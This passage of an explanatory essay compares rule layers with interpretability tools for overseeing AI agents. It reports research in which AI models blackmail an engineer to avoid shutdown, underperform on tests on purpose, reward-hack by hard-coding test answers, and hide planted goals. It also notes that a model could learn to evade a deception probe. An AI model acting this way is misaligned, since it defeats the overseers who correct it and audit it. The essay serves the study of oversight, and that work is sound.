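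On Warcraft maps of 30 by 30 squares, exact methods ran out of time and approximate ones produced a valid path less than 7% of the time, while CASPER's paths were always valid. CASPER also handled sums of numbers with up to 1,024 digits and solved 66% of Sudoku boards, compared with 25% for the best competing method that could run at that size.

The adjusted numbers are no longer the probabilities of each value given the rules, so reading them as risks would be a mistake. The result also depends on the order in which CASPER settles the outputs, which the designer chooses. Suppose a network gives 0.8 to "obstacle" and 0.6 to "accelerate", and the rule forbids having both. If CASPER settles "obstacle" first, the car has to hold back, but if it settles "accelerate" first, the car accelerates and the system reports that the road is clear. Both results obey the rule, so an overseer would need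 to check the order as well as the rule.

### Reasoning one moment at a time

The look-ahead shield became slow partly because it put several moments into one circuit. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that the next state depends only on the current one. Its system follows a set of sampled histories. For each history, it computes exact probabilities for the next moment where the possibilities are finite, samples what happens, then repeats. The amount of computation then grows with the number of moments, but not exponentially.

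The new system was tested on grid rooms from the game MiniHack. An earlier neurosymbolic system could not process a single ten-step sequence on a 3×3 grid within six hours. The new one took about a quarter of a second to process a whole batch, including the training calculations, on grids of 5×5 and 10×10. When it generated images of a character following a list of moves on the 10×10 grid, the character was in the right place 89.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

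In a second test, the models predicted whether monsters would kill the character. One model was given the rules of the game and used a neural network to learn how the monsters behave from ten-step sequences with one monster. On similar sequences, it was less accurate than the transformer, at 64.5% against 75.7% (averaged over deaths and survivals). With two monsters, it was more accurate, at 78.1% against the transformer's 68.6%.

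After training, the researchers also added a rule that closed off the area to the right of the character's starting point. When the character was instructed to go there, it stayed where it was. AIhub's *Relational neurosymbolic Markov models* (2026), by two of the researchers, says that none of the other models they tested could adopt such a rule without retraining. An overseer would want edits to take effect without retraining, but the system was generating pictures of a game, not controlling an agent. De Smet and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

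Each sampled history is easy to read because it lists where everything was and which rules applied. But the probabilities are approximate, and the samples can miss rare events. If a dangerous chain of events happens once in 1,000 runs, an overseer who reads 100 independent histories has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. For serious risks, it therefore makes sense to start some of the histories close to the danger.

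## What happens when the rules leave something out or the probabilities are wrong?

Even an exact calculation covers only the facts and rules that someone put in the program, and its result is right only if their probabilities are right. An overseer can question a wrong probability because it is written in the program, but a missing rule is harder to notice because nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

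### Exceptions nobody wrote down

A rule for when a rowing boat can carry people across a river should require oars, unbroken oars, and rowlocks that fit them, and someone will always think of another condition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper by McCarthy, illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a listener who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If the puzzle's wording excludes bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter. On hearing the usual solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

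McCarthy proposed a kind of default reasoning called circumscription. A program using it concludes that nothing prevents the boat from crossing unless the known facts imply otherwise, and withdraws that conclusion if a leak is added to those facts. ProbLog relies on a similar default, which is why the driving program gives a burst tyre no chance of causing a crash. McCarthy regarded such defaults as safe in puzzles, where by convention nothing relevant is missing, but as conjectures in real life.

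Adding probabilities doesn't solve the problem. McCarthy's objection was that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so at that stage there is nothing to attach a probability to. A designer can add a catch-all for hazards that nobody has thought of:

```
0.05 :: other_hazard.
crash :- other_hazard.
```

This raises the computed risk of braking from 0 to 0.05, which is more realistic, but it doesn't change how the car drives under Yang and colleagues' shield. The new line multiplies every action's safety by 0.95, and the shielding formula divides by the average safety, so the 0.95 cancels. To make the car more cautious, the designer would have to specify which actions the unknown hazard makes less safe, for example by giving the hazard a higher probability when the car accelerates.

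Expert systems, which applied handwritten rules to specialised tasks in the 1970s and 1980s, were often brittle for this reason. They worked on the cases their authors had in mind and could fail badly just outside them. Mycin, which advised doctors on infections, had concepts for diseases, symptoms and drugs but none for events in time, so it couldn't check whether a drug would work before the patient died. The Car Racing shield had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its rules had no predicate for the car's speed.

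### Eight unlikely violations

Even a complete set of rules can give a misleading answer when it combines many small probabilities. Suppose a guardrail has eight rules, each describing a different way for a response to be harmful, and gives each a probability of 0.1. If the eight are independent, the probability that at least one applies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.57$$

A guardrail might refuse any response whose probability of breaking at least one rule exceeds 0.5. If a response has an independent 10% chance of breaking each rule, that probability is 0.47 with six rules and 0.52 with seven. Adding the seventh rule could therefore block a response that is 90% likely to comply with it.

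Refusing may still be correct. If the response really has eight separate 10% chances of doing harm, it will do harm more often than not. But the same eight scores are compatible with very different risks:

| What the eight scores of 0.1 conceal | Actual probability of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Each violation happens 10% of the time, independently | 0.57 |
| Each happens only 2% of the time, independently | 0.15 |
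| Each happens 10% of the time, always together | 0.10 |
| Each happens 10% of the time, never two together | 0.80 |

The violations might occur together if the same thing, such as a request about knives, triggers all eight rules. PL-Guard uses only its strongest rule, so it would give 0.1 in every row. That is right in the third row but far too low in the first and last.

The second row is a failure of calibration. A system's probabilities are calibrated if events it rates at 0.1 happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Engineers can check this on labelled examples and adjust the scores to fit. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, an overconfident 0.99 becomes 0.91. This corrects individual scores but doesn't establish whether the violations occur together.

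### Two detectors in the same fog

A car that ignores an obstacle only if two detectors both miss it should be safer than a car with one. Suppose each detector misses 10% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they always fail from the same cause, such as fog, both miss 10% and the second detector adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint rate depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

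$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.01 + 0.09\,\rho$$

A correlation of only 0.2 raises the rate to 2.8%, nearly three times what it would be if the detectors were independent. The 10% figure for each detector is still correct, so checking the detectors separately won't reveal the problem.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but claims a benefit only if the sensors fail independently. A simple way to check for independence is to test both detectors on the same obstacles. When each misses 10% of 1,000 obstacles, they should miss about 10 together if their failures are independent and about 100 if their failures share a cause. The test has to include possible shared causes, such as fog, or it won't reveal them.

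### Networks that become certain without evidence

Assuming independence can also cause problems during training. With the car's stop rule, it pushed the network to favour one symbol without evidence. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in a network that reports whether a traffic light's red and green lights are on, under a rule that forbids both at once. Semantic loss reaches zero only when the network is certain that one of the lights is off, even if nothing in the image indicates which one.

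The researchers prove that this happens for every rule. A network with independent outputs can minimise semantic loss only by becoming certain about enough symbols to guarantee that the rule holds, whatever values the other symbols take. In digit addition, it must become certain about both digits. Every perfect solution is then a separate point with worse solutions in between, which makes it hard for training to move from a wrong reading to the right one.

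A network could avoid the problem by giving a probability to each combination of symbols. Two symbols have only 4 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so most systems assume the symbols are independent. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend designs that can represent more combinations, and cite experiments in which such designs did better.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes this, tracing the result to a non-standard version of semantic loss that leaves out negative examples, in which the rule is false. In its experiments, assuming independence helped because it kept the network from putting all its probability on one acceptable answer. This objection is reasonable for a task like addition, where many pairs of digits don't add up to 9. It seems weaker for a rule that the world never breaks, since no photograph of a working traffic light could serve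 as a negative example. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues have since extended the argument against assuming independence to symbols with the wrong meaning, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025).

This dispute matters most for networks that learn their symbols from rules. If engineers train a traffic-light detector on labelled images and then freeze it, semantic loss can't push it towards false certainty, though the detector can still be overconfident for other reasons.

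### Do symbolic agents cope better with change?

If explicit rules capture what matters in a task, an agent that uses them should still work when irrelevant details change. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) made this testable by altering Atari games through the game's memory. A larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), focused on changes that make games easier. One change stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and another removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. An agent that had learned the intended task should do at least as well on an easier version, so a lower score suggests that it had learned a shortcut.

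The researchers first checked that people find the altered games easier. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. Average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze and a bank-robbery game with extra police.

After training for 200 million frames, every type of agent did worse on average across about 30 altered versions of 17 games. SCoBots, whose decision trees choose actions from a list of objects, lost the least, about 20% of their score. On the 15 games that people had played, SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine, while IMPALA, a neural agent with a larger network than the others, lost more than half its score in 10. But each loss is measured against the agent's own score on the original games, and IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above expert human level.

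Symbolic agents degraded less, but the advantage depended on what changed. New colours hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, whereas most changes to the gameplay caused large drops in performance. A tree that learned to cross between moving cars may have no useful branch for parked ones. The resistance to colour changes may be partly due to the setup. If software reads an object's position from the game's memory, the object's colour never affects the policy, but a camera-based detector could fail to recognise a repainted car. Kristian Kersting co-wrote both this study and the SCoBots paper, so a test by another group would be useful.

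Noise and deliberate attacks usually reach a neurosymbolic agent through its perception network, and the resulting errors carry through the rules into the computed risk. For example, an attacker's sticker on an obstacle could lower the driving agent's estimated probability of an obstacle in front from 0.8 to 0.1. The computed risk of accelerating would then fall from 0.72 to 0.09, and the shielded car's probability of accelerating would double from 0.27 to 0.54, even though the rules are unchanged and the arithmetic is correct.

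Extra rules can catch some of these errors. A rule that obstacles don't vanish from one frame to the next would flag a sticker that made the detector miss an obstacle only from certain angles. Extra detectors help less than their separate error rates suggest, because their failures aren't independent when an attacker tries to fool them all at once.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose dealing with omissions and uncertainty by making every assumption explicit. They argue that tests alone can't support strong claims about a powerful AI system, because the world may change after the tests. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million miles safely and then become less safe as other drivers learn to be more aggressive around it. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, as they call their approach, developers would have to supply three things:

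- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a neural network that nobody can read. The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

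| Component | Weakest version | Version closest to probabilistic logic | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully checked | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Probabilistic logic whose symbols neural networks connect to the world | Everything people might want, in every context |
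| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A sound limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The driving program of Yang and colleagues is a small example of all three. Its crash rules model the world, `safe` is the specification, and ProbLog computes the probability of meeting it. The shield raises the car's probability of being safe from 0.52 to 0.68 and lets it drive, whereas a verifier with any reasonable limit on crashes would not allow it to drive.

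A proof about a model is useful only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula also assumes that somebody knows $\epsilon$.

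### Is the world model the weak link?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the situations that matter most. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers must now show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

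Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs, but their proof didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. In a closer comparison, developers have invested heavily in verifying self-driving cars, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

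Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof that relies on this limit holds for every temperature below it. Similarly, a driving model could assume that pedestrians might move in any direction at up to running speed, instead of predicting where each will go. Such a model avoids some false assurances but also forbids some safe actions.

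Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model. In one design, the verifier only has to check that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, not prove that the main controller is safe in the long run.

These replies reduce the problem, but a cautious limit can still leave something out. The temperature limit fails if there is a heat source that nobody modelled, and a generous allowance for pedestrians doesn't cover a falling tree. A monitor can catch such surprises only if it measures something they affect and the backup has time to respond. Monitoring still has a purpose when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition. One critic commented under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea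 but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, but it is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed".

The argument over DNA synthesis shows how much a system's default behavior matters. Dickson notes that predicting whether a new virus is harmful could require simulating a human body for years, while in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. One of the proposal's co-authors replied that a synthesis machine needs no such prediction if it makes only sequences on an approved list. An approved list largely avoids the qualification problem because it forbids whatever nobody has considered. However, someone must review every useful new sequence, and reviewers can still make mistakes.

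No comparable list exists for conversation. Dickson asks whose minds a model would have to include to predict whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for systems that science already describes well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people inspect those assumptions.

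Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical limits as well as practical ones. The paper argues in part that even simplified forms of the task of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Existing verification software still regularly solves particular cases.

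Where people can't write a world model by hand, a system can learn one from data, but its errors may be harder to see. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe. An error in one observation can enter the model's memory, distort a plan and persist through later training. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that software can verify, and cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces. Such measurements could help estimate $\epsilon$, though probably only for situations like those in the data.

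### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified gatekeeper. It has since changed direction twice.

In late 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to software for writing models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026 Ammann, by then programme director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now starts with cybersecurity.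 According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), its funding call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a proof about a program covers the code that runs, so much less of the outside world needs to be modelled. An earlier American military programme put verified software on a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

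Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. So the programme also funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Reviewers will probably need these tools, since people in the capture-the-flag experiments tended to approve rules that allowed their own side to lose.

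## How well can a purely neural policy be inspected and edited?

Building and reviewing a rule layer is easier to justify if an overseer couldn't get the same assurance by examining the network itself. Researchers now have several ways to inspect and edit a neural policy, and these produce useful clues and some working edits. It is much harder to determine reliably what the network will and won't do.

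### Reading and changing activations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so they are a natural place to look for what the network has computed about the current situation.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose engineers record a driving network's activations $h$ on images that people have labelled for pedestrians. They then fit numbers $w$ and $b$ so that

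$$P(\text{pedestrian}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels. If the probe is accurate on new images, the activations contain information about pedestrians. The network may still ignore that information when it chooses an action.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They are separate networks that learn to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

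$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one input. A language model usually writes a short description of each feature from the inputs that activate it. The description is a guess, so it needs checking just as a predicate's name does.

Activation steering changes the activations while the network runs, by adding a multiple of some vector $v$:

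$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Engineers often get $v$ by subtracting the activations on one input from those on a contrasting input. The edit takes effect immediately and does not change the weights.

Newer tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers, using derivatives averaged over many texts. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

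### A maze network with two goals

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside an agent's network, made in 2023, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, they always placed the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first predicted this choice without examining the network's internals, using about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. From three measurements of distance, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after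 accounting for the length of the route. The network's goal therefore seems to depend on how close the cheese looks. An observer who considered only the goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" would have missed this possibility.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels tracked the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something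 else that affects the network's decisions.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with two vectors, one for the presence of cheese and one for the top-right corner:

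| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent seeks the cheese much less |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on seeking the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | Agent seeks the corner more |
| Subtract the corner vector | Agent seeks the corner no less |

An overseer who wanted to correct this agent would have tried the second or fourth edit, and neither worked. The two edits that did work made the fault worse. By comparison, the researchers who found the fault in the Pong agent removed it by deleting one object from its inputs and retraining.

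### Audits for planted behaviour

Language models are much larger than the maze network, and researchers usually don't know what a given model has learned. To measure how well auditing works, they plant a behaviour in a model and see whether someone else can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams look for a hidden objective, which was reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the model is scored. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also reports that in another exercise, teams with only black-box access, who could query the models but not look inside them, failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

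People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator. Its 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

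| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the investigator's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without access to activations, but they need control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

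How well the interpretability tools worked depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

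The tools sometimes found the right clue, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A stronger investigator might have followed the clue, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

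### Recovering a hidden decision tree

A second benchmark bears more directly on whether people could do without written rules, because the planted behaviour is itself a set of rules. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees. Each model reads ten facts about a case and answers yes or no based on one to four of them. In one scenario the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and a typical tree might test whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI auditor is shown ten decisions and has to predict the others.

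Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models explained their answers. Some had learned to give the true reasons, some gave none, and some confidently gave reasons unrelated to the real tree. When the reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were missing or false, the best tools raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measured how much the answer would change if each fact in the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly described which facts were present instead of which ones decided the answer.

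These benchmarks may underrate some tools and overrate others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One of the unsuccessful tools, the logit lens, converts a model's intermediate activations into words. It tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when that model's abilities recovered more. Planting a behaviour can also leave traces in the activations that make it unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that arise more gradually in training may be harder to detect.

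### Behaviour nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched a model's responses to ordinary prompts for odd behaviour, rather than planting it, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was shown a line of code that adds a random number to a minimum, and it wrongly described the range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names `max` and `min` had caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`.

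The researchers then asked an AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether edits would change a model's behaviour. Giving the predictor access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words didn't improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the third tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

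This result is less discouraging for auditors than it looks, because the predictor could only read activations, whereas a real overseer can also run the edited prompt. A full investigation by this method cost only \$1 to \$2 and produced explanations that other people can check by repeating the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training. Neither they nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens.

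Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team has turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability", which works directly on safety problems and measures progress by experiment (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey adds that activations may matter more in future because recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so an overseer who reads only their text will miss more of it.

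### Editing by training

Engineers mostly correct neural policies by training them further. The difficulty is finding out how far a correction reaches. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example and counted how often it misbehaved:

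| Added training examples | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The AI also reasons about its ethics and values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because the advice was in ordinary conversations where the AI had no decision of its own to make. It also took about 1/28 as much data as the row above. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

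A low rate of misbehavior on test dilemmas can mislead an overseer into thinking a fault has been corrected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this, since their most direct correction was also their narrowest. Some training does carry over to very different situations, but nobody can yet tell which training will do so without measuring it.

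Measurement now takes fewer resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduced ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so an overseer would still need to know which faults to look for.

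### Constitutions

A neural policy can also come with a written statement of its goals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes in ordinary language how the model should act and why. Anyone can read it, and it covers topics like honesty and good judgement that would be very hard to express as predicates.

The constitution influences the model through training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model had applied the constitution's principles to test dilemmas that the constitution doesn't directly mention. The content of such a document also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different written principles before the same final training, and the models ended up with different values.

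Still, nothing in the running system checks each action against the constitution, just as nothing checks each action against a rule in a training loss. A model that blackmails in 19% of tests has the same constitution as one that never does. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so a model that can describe the document accurately may not have fully adopted it. If an overseer changes a sentence in the constitution, somebody has to retrain and test the model to find out what the change did.

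### The five tests compared

| Test | Rule layer | Neural policy with current tools |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | People can read each rule but often misjudge what a set of rules allows | Tools suggest causes, which an auditor then has to test |
| Grounded | Depends on the detectors behind the predicates | Has no predicates, but tools can give features misleading names |
| Binding | Yes, for the actions it covers, if it rejects every violation | Training makes violations rarer without ruling them out |
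| Editable | Changes apply at once but can release untested behaviour | Steering applies at once but unreliably, and training has effects that need measuring |
| Complete | Covers only what somebody wrote | Can respond well to unforeseen cases, with no list of what it covers |

The rule layer's clearest advantage is that it can strictly prevent an action. No method in this section can guarantee that an agent will never cancel another customer's ticket, but a few lines of code can. Rules are also easier to edit, at least for faults that someone can describe with existing predicates, because correcting a network through further training may alter any of its weights.

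Rule layers have a smaller advantage over neural policies in readability than it first appears, because people can read rules without understanding them, as the capture-the-flag experiments showed. An overseer of a neural policy at least knows that an interpretability tool's output is only a hypothesis. But the overseer of a rule layer can use software to search the rules for a bad case, which isn't possible with a tool's list of suggestive features.

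The neural policy does best on completeness. A model trained on good principles may refuse to take part in a kind of fraud that no rule mentions, while a rule layer will let it through. But an overseer can't tell beforehand which unforeseen cases the training covers.

Ideally, the same auditors would examine the same agent twice, once with a readable rule layer and once with interpretability tools. The tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues had no rule layer, and their auditors were AI agents. The condition in which Pando's models gave true reasons is a rough substitute. In that condition, short, accurate statements of the rule helped the auditor at least as much as any view of the activations. The Pando models would also suit a direct comparison because their hidden trees are already written down. One group of auditors could receive the tree,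 another could receive the network and interpretability tools, and both could predict the same decisions.

### Using both together

Interpretability tools can help check grounding, which rule layers can't check by themselves. Suppose a driving network has channels that feed the predicate "pedestrian". Engineers could repeat the swap that Mini and colleagues used in the maze, replacing those channels' activations with activations from another image. If both images show a pedestrian in the same place, the car's action should stay the same. If only one does, the predicate should change. If the action often changed in the first case, that would suggest concept leakage, where the channels carry more information than the predicate's name implies. The swap could also show where in the network that extra information enters.

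Attribution tools can suggest what a detector responds to. If a pedestrian detector has learned to rely on the stripes of a crossing, a tool that measures how much each part of the image affects the output might highlight them. The engineers should then hide the stripes and check whether the detector still finds pedestrians. They should run similar tests even if the tool finds nothing wrong, because importance maps showed no sign of the fault in the Pong agents.

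A probe can also supply a predicate for a rule layer to use. For example, a company might train a probe to detect deception from a language model's activations. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tool calls are deceptive, and the probe flags 9 of them along with 2% of honest calls. That would produce about 200 false alarms for 9 real ones, too many for an overseer to review carefully. A rule could hold a call for review only if the probe flags it and the call would delete data or move money. If all the deceptive calls and 5% of the honest ones would do either of these things, the false alarms fall to about 10. The overseer can read and adjust the rule, but whether the probe really detects deception still depends on the network. Further training could change that, particularly if it penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, because the model might then learn to deceive in ways that the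 probe misses.
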